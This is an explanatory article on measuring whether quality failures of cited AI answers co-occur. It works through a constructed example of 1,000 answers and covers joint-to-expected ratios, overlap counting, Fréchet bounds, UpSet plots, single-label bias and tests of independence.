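# Do the quality dimensions of AI answers fail independently? Comparing joint failure rates with marginal rates

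## What it means for quality dimensions to fail independently

Many AI systems answer questions by first using a retrieval system, often an ordinary search engine, to find pages that may hold the answer. A language model then writes a reply based on the question and those pages, with links to the pages meant to support each statement. This general method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of such products, distinguishes generative search engines, which summarize what they retrieve, from deep research agents, which work through many steps and write long reports. Both give readers links that are supposed to lead to the evidence.

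An AI answer that cites sources can still fail in several ways, so evaluators grade answers on separate quality dimensions. Faithfulness is whether the answer accurately reports what its cited source says. Source quality is whether the cited source is credible enough for the subject. Query fit is whether the answer or source serves what the user asked for. For example, an answer can be faithful to a poor source, or it can accurately report good sources without giving users what they asked for.

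Failure rates for individual quality dimensions don't show whether the same answers fail on several of them. Failures may be independent, so that failing on one dimension doesn't change the chance of failing on another. They may also occur together less often than independence predicts, or more often, so that a small share of answers is bad in every respect. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the largest study to take a position on this, graded 761,495 citations from ten commercial models and concluded that its three dimensions fail independently.

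### Each dimension failing alone

Seo and colleagues give an example in which only source quality fails. A user asked why one should avoid exercise after donating blood. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that dizziness, fatigue, faintness, bleeding and bruising become more likely, and cited a fitness app's blog with almost identical text. On a scale of 1 to 5, the citation scored 5 for both faithfulness and fit but 1 for source quality, because the rubric gives personal and social-media blogs the lowest grade on medical subjects.

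In the same study's example for faithfulness, the question was under what definition of "significant" 99 percent of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% did not die, and cited an archived page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Source quality and fit both scored 5, but faithfulness scored 1 because neither the figure nor the commentary around it appears on the page. However, the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a survival rate of 99.4%. A grader who allowed arithmetic would have accepted the number. Every failure rate therefore depends on what the grading rule counts as a failure.

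*A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering*, an essay from the research organization TAIRC, gives an example of fit failing alone. A user asks about two organizations, and the system finds strong evidence on one and nothing useful on the other. It correctly summarizes what it found and adds a valid citation, but leaves half the question unanswered. Seo and colleagues instead judge fit by comparing the purpose of the source with the intent of the question. Under their scoring tables, a company's promotional page about software, cited accurately for a plain factual question, would pass on source quality with a 3 and fail on fit with a 1.

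### How separate grading developed

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) is one of two frameworks from 2023 that made separate grading common. It proposed scores for faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance, all computed by prompting a language model. For faithfulness, the model splits an answer into short statements and checks each against the retrieved text; the score is the share of statements that the text supports. For answer relevance, the model writes questions that the answer would suit, and the score is their average similarity to the real question. This score does not depend on whether the answer is true. Context relevance is the share of retrieved sentences that help to answer the question.

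*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) kept the same three dimensions but trained a separate judge, a language model used for grading, for each one. Every judge gives a pass or a fail to the same triple of question, passage and answer, and ARES averages the labels for each dimension across all triples. The same labels could have been used to count the triples that failed on two or three dimensions at once, which the three averages don't show. Neither framework measured source quality in the sense used here. Context relevance measures how focused a passage is, so a blog full of useful sentences can score high.

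Current practice divides evaluation further. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running evaluation campaign in which human assessors score each document's relevance from 0 to 4. Separate steps measure completeness by "nuggets", the key pieces of information a good answer should contain, and check each sentence against the document it cites. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) follows a benchmark that scores comprehensiveness, insight and instruction-following separately from citation accuracy. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each citation's link works, whether the page is relevant to the claim, and whether it supports the facts.

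### Failure rates and the product rule

To count failures, an evaluator must set a failure threshold, the grade at or below which an item fails. Seo and colleagues set it at 2 out of 5 on each dimension. Oddly, a claim that contradicts its source scores 3 under their faithfulness rubric and so does not count as unfaithful, whereas a claim that is absent from the source scores 1 and does. Contradictions make up only 1.1% of their citations, so the effect on the totals is small.

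Let A be the event that an item fails on faithfulness and B the event that it fails on source quality. The marginal failure rate P(A) is the share of all graded items that fail on faithfulness, whatever happens on the other dimensions. The joint failure rate P(A and B) is the share that fail on both. The two failures are independent when

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B).

If 20% of items are unfaithful and 25% have poor sources, independence means that 5% (20% × 25%) have both faults. Equivalently, P(unfaithful given poor sources) = P(unfaithful), so 20% of the items with poor sources are unfaithful, the same rate as among all items.

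The product on the right-hand side is the expected joint rate. Dividing the observed joint rate by it gives the joint-to-expected ratio. The ratio is 1 if failures are independent, above 1 if they occur together more often than expected, and below 1 if they occur together less often. For three dimensions, the expected rate of triple failure is the product of all three marginal rates.

### Different in meaning, yet failing together

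Evaluators use "independent" to mean either that two dimensions measure different things or that failures on one are statistically unrelated to failures on the other. *Beyond Confidence Scores*, a preprint that argues against single quality scores, uses the first sense when it calls for "orthogonal dimensions measuring independent concerns". Source credibility and claim support are independent in this sense because a system can fail on one while passing on the other, and each failure calls for a different repair. The single-dimension failures above show that the dimensions are distinct, but not how often failures on them coincide. Distinct quantities can still be correlated, as height and weight are across people.

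Two quality dimensions can also be strongly correlated without being the same. *CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025) defined five measures of answer quality and tested them on biomedical questions. Answer correctness measures whether the claims in an answer are accurate compared with a reference answer. Information recall measures how much of the reference answer's essential content the answer covers. A short answer can be perfectly correct and leave out most of that content, but the two scores were strongly correlated in the tests.

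Patel, Mulkar and colleagues at Amazon (2025) call the six measures in *THELMA* "interdependent" and use the patterns among them to diagnose faults. When the retrieved sources and the answer both cover little of the question, they suspect the retriever or a gap in the document collection. When the sources cover little but the answer covers a lot, and much of the answer lacks support, they conclude that the model has been answering from its own memory, and advise changing the prompt. Two scores fall together in the first pattern, while in the second a good score for the answer's coverage accompanies a bad score for support. Both patterns start with sources that cover too little of the question, and only counting cases can show which to expect, because it doesn't follow from the definitions of the measures.

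*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed catalogue of errors, but its categories alone do not show whether the errors occur independently. Distinct errors can occur together to any degree, and a shared cause, such as a hard question, can produce several in one answer.

### The unit of analysis

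A joint failure rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. The smallest common unit is the claim, a single statement within an answer. The next is the citation, which pairs a claim or short passage with one source, and the largest is the whole answer. One reason to check individual claims, which *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) draws from earlier citation studies, is that a link can be present without supporting the sentence it is attached to. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues use two grids with statements as rows and sources as columns. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it.

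Some qualities can only be judged from the whole answer. For example, an evaluator can't tell from a single citation that half of the question went unanswered. To compare fit with faithfulness, an evaluator may therefore have to combine claim-level grades into one verdict per answer, which changes the rates a great deal. Seo and colleagues found that 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed on faithfulness, but the model averaged 12.7 citations per response, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one such failure.

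Combining citation results into a result for the whole answer can also create joint failures that no single citation has. For example, one citation in an answer might misstate a sound government report, while another accurately reports an unsuitable blog. Neither citation fails on both dimensions, but the answer does if one bad citation is enough to fail it on a dimension. Joint failure rates for citations and for answers are therefore different quantities, and it makes no sense to compare one with an expected rate computed from the other.

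### A constructed example of 1,000 answers

Suppose graders give each of 1,000 answers a separate pass or fail for faithfulness, source quality and query fit. The counts below are invented, and each answer is counted in exactly one row.

| Dimensions on which the answer fails | Answers |
|---|---:|
| Faithfulness only | 90 |
| Source quality only | 140 |
| Query fit only | 30 |
| Faithfulness and source quality, but not fit | 60 |
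| Faithfulness and query fit, but not source quality | 20 |
| Source quality and query fit, but not faithfulness | 20 |
| All three | 30 |
| None | 610 |
| **Total** | **1,000** |

The four rows that involve faithfulness add up to 90 + 60 + 20 + 30 = 200 failures, a marginal rate of 20%. The same calculation gives 250 failures (25%) for source quality and 100 (10%) for query fit. If the three dimensions failed independently, the expected rate of triple failure would be 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 5 answers in 1,000. The actual number is 30, so the joint-to-expected ratio is 6.

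The test of independence is whether triple failures are as rare as the marginal rates imply. Most faulty answers in the same table fail on only one dimension (260, compared with 30 that fail on all three), but this has no bearing on independence, because triple failures would be rare under independence too.

### What depends on the answer

Dependence between quality dimensions affects whether an easy check can replace a laborious one. A team that checked only source quality in the constructed data would flag 250 answers, and 90 of those would also be unfaithful. Flagging 250 answers at random would catch about 50 unfaithful ones. The source check is therefore informative about faithfulness, but the team would still miss 110 of the 200 unfaithful answers.

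Onweller and colleagues report that for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every link worked and 93.7% of cited pages were relevant to the claim, but only 47.7% supported the facts. Since at most 6.3% of the citations were irrelevant, at least 46% must have been relevant but unsupported, so a relevance check cannot replace a factual one here. We can't tell from these averages whether the two failures are independent. If they were, about 3.3% of citations would fail both checks, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 6.3%.

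Combined scores can also obscure whether failures occur together. The constructed answers have 550 failures, an average of 0.55 each. If the same failures were distributed independently, the average would still be 0.55, but the number of triple failures would drop from 30 to 5.

The difference matters to readers because triple failures leave them with little to fall back on. Seo and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked whether probiotics lower the chance of illness after swimming in dirty water. Perplexity's Sonar model cited a probiotics seller's blog for claims about resisting germs. The page was promotional, unsuitable for a medical subject, and mostly about the toxicity of pool chemicals. A search of its text found none of six key terms from the cited passage. If the answer had misquoted a public health agency's page instead, the reader could at least have found sound information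 by following the link.

Reliability estimates that multiply marginal rates need no joint data, but they can be wrong when failures are not independent. In the constructed data, the pass rates are 80%, 75% and 90%. Multiplying them gives an estimate that 54% of answers are free of faults, while the true share is 61%. Multiplication also underestimates the share of answers that fail on all three dimensions, by a factor of six.

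Some published metrics multiply quality scores. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tests a small model that runs on a laptop and argues against reporting citation quality as one number, since an agent can support its claims with the wrong sources or cite the right ones without supporting its claims. Yet its headline measure for comparing set-ups is a product of faithfulness (how well the agent supports its claims) and citation recall (the share of the correct papers that it cites). In one run, average faithfulness was 0.580 and average recall was 0.604, which multiply to 0.350, but the reported figure is 0.328. Chaganti probably multiplied the two scores within each of the 63 tasks and then averaged the results. If so, the gap reflects a negative covariance between the scores, meaning that the agent tended to support its claims less well on tasks where it cited more of the right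 papers. The product of the averages exceeds the reported figure in all eight runs, though in two of them only by about 0.001, which is close to rounding error.

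## Breaking failures into separate and overlapping groups

A Venn diagram of the 1,000 constructed answers has three overlapping circles, one for the failures on each dimension. Each answer lies inside or outside each circle, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 exclusive regions, including the area outside all three. Each region corresponds to one row of the constructed table.

An inclusive overlap contains all the answers that fail on the named dimensions, whether or not they also fail on others. For example, 60 of the constructed answers fail on faithfulness and source quality but pass on fit, and another 30 fail on all three. The exclusive region for faithfulness and source quality therefore has 60 answers, while the inclusive overlap has 90. Joint failure rates use the inclusive overlap, so the rate for this pair is 9%.

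| Pair of dimensions | Exclusive region | Inclusive overlap | Expected overlap if independent | Joint-to-expected ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faithfulness and source quality | 60 | 90 | 50 | 1.8 |
| Faithfulness and query fit | 20 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Source quality and query fit | 20 | 50 | 25 | 2.0 |

If two dimensions fail independently, the product of their marginal failure rates predicts the inclusive overlap, because the marginal rates also ignore the third dimension. Comparing that product with the exclusive region gives the wrong answer. For source quality and fit, the exclusive region contains 20 answers, fewer than the expected 25, which suggests that the two failures occur together less often than they would by chance. But the inclusive overlap contains 50 answers, twice the expected number.

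Some software offers both counts, so readers may need to check which one a chart shows. *FLAME*, a web tool for comparing lists of genes, has an "intersections" mode, in which one gene can appear in several combinations, and a separate "distinct intersections" mode.

### Inclusion–exclusion and the any-failure rate

The constructed answers have 200 + 250 + 100 = 550 failures, but fewer than 550 answers are faulty, because an answer with two faults appears twice in this sum. The inclusion–exclusion formula corrects for the repeats. With A for a faithfulness failure, B for a source-quality failure and C for a fit failure, the any-failure rate is

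P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C).

The last term is needed because the formula first adds each triple failure three times and then subtracts it three times. In the constructed data, this gives 550 − (90 + 50 + 50) + 30 = 390 faulty answers, or 39%. If the failures were independent, 54% of answers would be free of faults, so the any-failure rate would be 46%.

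In the constructed data, the 550 failures fall on 390 answers, an average of 1.41 per faulty answer. Under independence, they would fall on 460 answers, an average of 1.20. More overlap therefore concentrates the same number of failures in fewer answers, and 130 answers have at least two failures, compared with 85 under independence.

Whether overlap is good or bad depends on how people use the answers. A team that discards every faulty answer would prefer overlap because it keeps 610 answers instead of 540. A reader who can tolerate one fault in an answer but not three would prefer the failures to be spread out. The any-failure rate can also fall without any dimension improving, if the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer answers.

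### How much one repair achieves

If a team eliminated every faithfulness failure and nothing else changed, the number of faulty answers would drop from 390 to 300. Of the 200 unfaithful answers, only the 90 in the faithfulness-only region would become free of faults, because the other 110 also have poor sources, poor fit or both. If the dimensions failed independently, the same repair would clear 135 answers.

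The benefit of a repair also depends on which repairs came before it. Fixing every fit failure first would clear 30 answers, while fixing them last, after faithfulness and source quality, would clear 100. For a team that can make only one repair, the relevant count is the number of answers that fail on each dimension alone, which is highest for source quality, at 140. These counts assume that each repair fixes only one kind of failure, but a repair to a shared cause could remove several failures from an answer at once.

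Leung and colleagues changed how their question-answering system splits documents into passages, and gave the language model more passages to work from. The number of wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Errors that their automated classifier attributed to splitting, finding or ranking passages fell from 560 to 246, but those it attributed to the language model rose slightly, from 272 to 288. Some answers may have had both kinds of error from the start, and the classifier attributed them to the model only once the right passages were reaching it. The extra passages may also have led the model to make new errors. We can't tell these explanations apart from the totals, because the classifier assigned each wrong answer to only one stage.

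### Recovering overlaps that a study left out

A study may publish only part of the breakdown. Seo and colleagues, for example, report the marginal failure rate for each of three dimensions, how often each fails alone, and how often all three fail together, but not how often each pair fails without the third. Those seven numbers are enough to calculate the three missing ones.

The method uses the fact that each circle consists of four exclusive regions. In the constructed data, suppose we know everything except the three regions with exactly two faults. Let x be the number of answers that fail on faithfulness and source quality only, y the number that fail on faithfulness and fit only, and z the number that fail on source quality and fit only. The three marginal counts then give three equations:

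- Faithfulness: 90 + x + y + 30 = 200, so x + y = 80.
- Source quality: 140 + x + z + 30 = 250, so x + z = 80.
- Query fit: 30 + y + z + 30 = 100, so y + z = 40.

Adding the three equations counts each unknown twice, so x + y + z = (80 + 80 + 40)/2 = 100. Subtracting each equation from this total gives x = 60, y = 20 and z = 20, as in the original table. Adding the 30 triple failures back to each region gives inclusive overlaps of 90, 50 and 50.

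The solution can also be used to check the published numbers, because a clearly negative region means they can't all describe the same items under the same failure thresholds. If the marginal and single-only percentages are rounded to one decimal place, each could be off by up to 0.05 percentage points, and a recovered region could be off by up to 0.15 points even if the triple count is exact. That hardly affects a region of 6%, but it could be a large part of a region of 0.3%.

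This method works only if the single-only regions are known. With just the marginals and the triple region, there would be six unknown regions and three equations. Adding the any-failure rate would give the sum of the three inclusive overlaps (here 550 + 30 − 390 = 190), but not each pair's overlap. The method also stops working at four dimensions. Even if all the marginals, the single-only regions and the region for failing on everything were known, there would be ten unknown regions and four equations.

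### Bounds from marginal rates alone

If a study publishes only marginal rates, we can still put limits on the joint rate. Two failures can't coincide more often than the rarer one occurs. If their rates add up to more than 100%, they must also coincide on at least the excess. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

For faithfulness and source quality in the constructed data, the joint failure rate must be between 0 and 20%. It would be 5% if the failures were independent, and it is actually 9%. The lower bound is above zero only when the two dimensions' failure rates add up to more than 100%. For example, if two dimensions failed on 60% and 70% of answers, at least 30% would fail on both.

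The bounds also limit the joint-to-expected ratio, which can't exceed 1 divided by the larger marginal rate. The maximum for faithfulness and source quality is 1/0.25 = 4. If one dimension failed on half of all answers, the maximum would be 2, so a ratio of 1.8 would be close to the strongest possible dependence. This makes ratios hard to compare between pairs with very different failure rates. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, found a similar problem with several common measures of dependence, which could reverse the apparent order of two experimental conditions when the failure rates differed.

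For three dimensions, the triple failure rate can't exceed the smallest marginal rate, which is 10% in the constructed data. If failures were independent, the triple failure rate would be 0.5%, so the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20. The any-failure rate must be at least the largest marginal rate and at most the sum of all three, so it lies between 25% and 55%. The marginal rates alone leave these ranges too wide to settle whether failures are independent.

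Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The method includes bounds for dependence, and Srivastava asks evaluators to disclose failures that share a cause. Bhardwaj and colleagues show why the bounds are often too wide to use. They study chains of AI agents that succeed only if every agent does. For a chain of m agents, the guaranteed success rate is zero whenever the agents' average success rate is below 1 − 1/m, which is 75% for four agents. But assuming independence would have been a poor substitute in their main experiment, because two copies of the same model failed together on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed.

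To solve this, they measure how often the agents succeed together, then calculate the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. In data from a four-stage chain, going from ten measured rates to fourteen (probably by adding the rates for three stages at a time) narrowed the range of possible reliabilities by 85.7% and raised the reliability they could certify from 0.2455 to 0.4116. An evaluator who has graded every answer on every dimension can do better by counting the joint failures directly, which requires no further grading.

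### When an UpSet plot is clearer than a Venn diagram

The number of exclusive regions doubles with each added dimension. Four dimensions give 16 regions, and six, as in Amazon's THELMA, give 64. *UpSetR* (Conway, Lex and Gehlenborg, 2017) points out that even with fewer regions, the irregular areas in a Venn diagram make it hard to see which overlap is largest. UpSet's *Visualizing Intersecting Sets*, a website about an alternative chart, puts the practical limit for Venn diagrams at three or four sets.

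*UpSet* (Lex, Gehlenborg and colleagues, 2014) introduced that alternative. An UpSet plot arranges the combinations in a grid, with filled circles marking the sets in each one. A bar beside each combination shows its size, and a second group of bars shows the total size of each set. The bars start from a common line, so readers can compare them easily. The table below arranges the constructed data in the same way, with numbers instead of bars.

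| Fails on faithfulness | Fails on source quality | Fails on query fit | Answers | Expected if independent | Difference |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|---:|---:|---:|
| | ● | | 140 | 180 | −40 |
| ● | | | 90 | 135 | −45 |
| ● | ● | | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| | | ● | 30 | 60 | −30 |
| ● | ● | ● | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| ● | | ● | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| | ● | ● | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| | | | 610 | 540 | +70 |

The expected numbers here are for exclusive regions, so the calculation includes pass rates as well as failure rates. For source quality alone, the expected share is 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 18%. More answers than expected have no faults, more have all three, and fewer have exactly one. Source quality and fit fail together in 25 more answers than expected, and all of that excess is in the triple region, so the zero difference for the region where only these two fail does not mean that they fail independently.

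Lex (2015), in the talk *UpSet*, describes a "deviation" measure that makes the same kind of comparison. If two sets each contain half of all items, independence predicts an overlap of 25%, so an observed overlap of 40% is above expectation and one of 10% is below it. A significance test is needed to judge whether such a difference could be due to chance. Lex says UpSet plots work comfortably for up to about 15 sets, because in most datasets many of the possible combinations are empty.

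An UpSet plot can still mislead if it leaves out the total size of each set. *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (McNutt, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 80 published plots and found that 18 omitted these totals. Readers need them to judge an overlap, because two large sets can have a large overlap even if they are only weakly related. A plot of failures should also include the answers with no faults, because looking only at failed answers can make independent failures look negatively correlated.

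A Venn diagram is good enough for explaining three overlapping dimensions. An UpSet plot is better if readers need to compare the regions, or if there are more than three dimensions. McNutt and colleagues tested 83 sighted people in what they describe as the first user study of UpSet plots, and concluded that people could understand them after little instruction.

### How single labels hide overlap

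All of these methods require separate grades on each dimension. Some error studies instead give each failure a single label, which hides the overlaps. Suppose a grader checks the constructed answers for faithfulness, then source quality, then fit, and records only the first fault found. The 390 faulty answers are then recorded as 200 faithfulness failures, 160 source failures and 30 fit failures. Checking in the opposite order gives 90 faithfulness failures, 200 source failures and 100 fit failures. The share labelled as unfaithful drops from 51% to 23% for the same answers, because the category checked first receives all of its failures and the category checked last receives only those it shares with no other category.

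Single labels can be useful for deciding what to fix. *AgentRx* (2026) gives one label to the step at which an AI agent's task became unrecoverable, while acknowledging that several kinds of failure may appear during the task. Leung and colleagues also note that error types often occur together, but assign each wrong answer to one stage of the system. Their human annotators chose the earliest stage that went wrong, while their best automated method started with the last stage, the language model, and worked backward. The automated method attributed 122 of 377 errors to the language model, while the annotators attributed 93 to it. The method and the annotators chose the same stage in 57.8% of cases, compared with 47.5% for a version that worked forward. That version also had different information, so the order may not explain the whole gap.

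Evaluators can preserve the overlaps by letting graders apply several labels at once, though graders may still disagree about which labels apply. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) used four categories that could apply to the same run of a multi-agent system. Three annotators labelled the runs independently, and a fourth person then reviewed their work. The final labels differed from the three annotators' combined labels in 113 of 536 runs.

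### Beesetty's test of a single-label taxonomy

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) measured how much the order of tests matters in practice. Twelve language models attempted 22 grade-school mathematics problems in eleven languages. The problems came from only eight basic structures, with different numbers substituted. Excluding technical errors, 1,546 of the 2,316 graded solutions were failures.

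A fixed judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received each question, the correct answer and the model's solution. It checked separately for evidence of three kinds of failure, quoting the relevant text or writing "none". In "compositional collapse", the model identifies a necessary part of the problem but then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are correct but a later error carries through the rest of the solution. "Format instability" means breaking a required output format. A fourth category, "mismodeling", covered failures with no evidence of the other three. To give each failure one label, the classifier tested the categories in a fixed order, starting with collapse, and stopped at the first match.

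Collapse appeared to be the most common failure in every model. However, 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and 761 of those had evidence for collapse and drift only. When Beesetty tested drift first, it became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. The leftover category always comes last in effect, so the other categories can be tested in six possible orders. Across these orders, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%.

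These ranges reflect overlap between the groups. About 76% of failures had evidence of collapse, and about 26% had evidence of collapse alone. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Beesetty withdrew the original ranking and instead reported the share of each model's failures with any evidence of collapse, which doesn't depend on the order.

The 50.1% figure also depends on the judge and the models. It falls to 38.7% without the four models that solved fewer than 10% of the problems. The judge may also have found too much overlap, because it was told to look for every kind of failure in every solution. To check its labels, native speakers of all eleven languages reviewed 179 solutions. Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers and the judge agreed almost perfectly on whether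 the answer was correct (0.932), but little more than chance would produce on whether a wrong answer showed collapse (0.093). In the 142 solutions that the reviewers considered wrong, the judge found collapse in 66.2% and the reviewers in 36.6%.

To test whether agreement was low because the category was too vague to apply consistently, a second native speaker for each language graded the same 142 solutions. On the 121 with definite labels from both rounds, the two sets of human reviewers agreed reasonably well (0.659), while neither set's agreement with the judge exceeded 0.094. Beesetty then gave the same judge model the instructions written for the reviewers. On the 106 solutions that could be compared, its agreement with the second reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the judge's original instructions. The reviewers did not grade drift, so we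 can't tell how much the two categories would have overlapped in their labels.

The study covers one subject and one taxonomy that Beesetty devised, so the size of the effect may not carry over to graded citations. But the order of tests will matter in any single-label scheme whose categories overlap. Beesetty recommends four checks before comparing failure rates across models, including repeating the classification with the tests in a different order and reporting how many failures have evidence for more than one category. These two checks require no new grading.

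Evaluators should also have people review a sample that includes difficult cases. An early sample in six languages suggested that the judge and the reviewers found collapse at nearly the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%), because the first reviews to come back were for the languages on which the models did best. Finally, evaluators should trace any consistent gap between judge and reviewers to particular items. In this study, much of the gap came from two problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations had lost a phrase saying that certain puppies had spots. The answer key gave 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, and the judge often labelled the mismatch as collapse. The judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as the reviewers did over the whole sample, but 1.17 times as often without those two problems.

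## Testing whether two dimensions fail independently

In the constructed data, 90 answers are both unfaithful and poorly sourced, but only 50 would be expected if the two failures were independent. With real answers, an evaluator has to ask how large the difference from independence is and whether chance alone could have produced it. To answer both questions, the evaluator starts with a two-by-two table that sorts answers by whether they pass or fail on each of two dimensions. The table below leaves out query fit because testing three dimensions together requires other methods. Expected counts are in parentheses.

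| | Poor source | Adequate source | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfaithful | 90 (50) | 110 (150) | 200 |
| Faithful | 160 (200) | 640 (600) | 800 |
| **Total** | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Each expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of answers. The observed and expected counts differ by 40 in every cell because the totals leave only one count free to vary. Once we know that 90 answers have both faults, we can find the other three counts by subtraction.

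### Three measures of dependence

The joint-to-expected ratio for this table is 1.8. The ratio is easy to interpret, but the marginal rates cap it at 4 here, and it changes if we count passes instead of failures. The number of answers that pass on both dimensions is only 640/600 = 1.07 times the expected number.

The odds ratio compares the odds of one failure with and without the other. Among answers with poor sources, 90 are unfaithful and 160 are faithful, so the odds of unfaithfulness are 90/160 = 0.56. Among answers with adequate sources, they are 110/640 = 0.17. Dividing the first by the second gives

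odds ratio = (90 × 640)/(110 × 160) = 3.27.

An odds ratio of 1 means that the two failures are independent, and a higher value means that they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The odds ratio here is 3.27, but the probability of unfaithfulness is 2.45 times as high with a poor source (36%) as with an adequate one (14.7%).

The phi coefficient (φ) is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each failure coded as 1 and each pass as 0:

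φ = (90 × 640 − 110 × 160)/√(200 × 800 × 250 × 750) = 0.23.

Phi is 0 under independence. It reaches 1 only if the two dimensions fail on exactly the same answers, which is impossible when their marginal rates differ. Even if all 200 unfaithful answers had poor sources, another 50 answers with poor sources would be faithful, and phi would be 0.87. If a is the smaller marginal rate and b the larger, the highest possible phi is √(a(1 − b)/(b(1 − a))). The marginal rates also limit how negative phi can be. If two dimensions each fail on 1% of answers and never fail together, phi is only −0.01.

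These limits can change which pair of dimensions looks most dependent:

| Pair of dimensions | Joint-to-expected ratio | Odds ratio | Phi | Highest possible phi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faithfulness and source quality | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Faithfulness and query fit | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Source quality and query fit | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Source quality and fit are more strongly dependent than faithfulness and source quality by the first two measures, but less so by phi. *A geometric power analysis for general log-linear models* (2023) has a similar example, in which the chi-square statistic and the odds ratio rank two tables in opposite orders. Its explanation is that any odds ratio is compatible with any set of marginal totals, so the same odds ratio can occur with very different chi-square values.

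To see how much the marginal rates matter, suppose faithfulness and source quality failed a tenth as often, on 2% and 2.5% of answers, with the odds ratio still at 3.27. The joint failure rate would be about 0.149%, compared with 0.05% under independence. The joint-to-expected ratio would rise from 1.8 to 3.0, while phi would fall from 0.23 to 0.045.

Hidalgo, Blumm and colleagues (2009) ran into both problems in *A Dynamic Network Approach for the Study of Human Phenotypes*, when they searched the hospital records of 13 million older Americans for diseases that occur together. The joint-to-expected ratio, which they call relative risk, exaggerated links between rare diseases, and phi understated links between a rare disease and a common one. As a result, their map of related diseases based on the ratio consisted mostly of uncommon illnesses, and their map based on phi consisted mostly of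 common ones.

For a single pair of dimensions, the joint-to-expected ratio is probably the clearest measure, as long as the marginal rates appear beside it. The odds ratio is better for comparing pairs, or systems with different failure rates.

### Could chance explain the difference?

Pearson's chi-square test adds up the squared differences between observed counts (O) and expected counts (E), each divided by the expected count:

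χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E = 40²/50 + 40²/150 + 40²/200 + 40²/600 = 53.3.

If the two failures were independent, chi-square would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of samples, so evaluators often treat values above 3.84 as statistically significant. The p-value is the chance of getting a chi-square at least as large as the observed one if the failures are independent. For a chi-square of 53.3, it is less than one in a trillion.

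The G-test uses the same counts in a different formula:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E) = 48.8.

The G-test compares how likely the observed counts are under independence and under the best-fitting proportions. It uses the same 3.84 threshold as the chi-squared test, and in large samples the two tests nearly always agree. Dividing G by twice the number of answers gives the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the result on one dimension reduces uncertainty about the other. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) uses both mutual information and phi, the correlation between failures, to measure whether pairs of language models fail on the same tasks. The calculation is the same for two quality dimensions of one answer.

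Chi-square and G both grow with the number of answers, so neither measures the strength of dependence. In a two-by-two table, chi-square equals the number of answers times φ². With 100 answers in the same proportions, it would be 5.3 instead of 53.3, although the dependence would be just as strong.

McNemar's test also uses a two-by-two table, but it tests whether the two marginal failure rates are equal, not whether the failures are independent. It compares the 110 answers that fail only on faithfulness with the 160 that fail only on source quality. Two dimensions can be strongly dependent or independent whether or not their failure rates are equal.

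### Small counts

The chi-square threshold is an approximation that works poorly when expected counts are low. A common rule, which *Statistics decrypted* repeats, is to use Fisher's exact test if any expected count in a two-by-two table is below 5. Fisher's test takes the row and column totals as given and calculates the exact probability of every table with those totals. The two-sided p-value is the combined probability of all tables no more likely than the observed one.

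Suppose a team grades 40 answers and finds that six are unfaithful and five have poor sources, including three with both faults. If the faults were independent, the expected number of answers with both would be 6 × 5/40 = 0.75. Given these totals, the probability of exactly three joint failures would be 1.71%, of four 0.08%, and of five less than 0.001%. Zero, one and two joint failures are each more likely than three, so the p-value is the sum of those three probabilities, 0.018. The chi-square test would give 0.003, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

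Fisher's test tends to err in the other direction. It treats the total number of failures on each dimension as fixed, although an evaluator who grades 40 answers doesn't know those totals in advance. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* recommends exact tests that don't make this assumption, which are usually better at detecting dependence.

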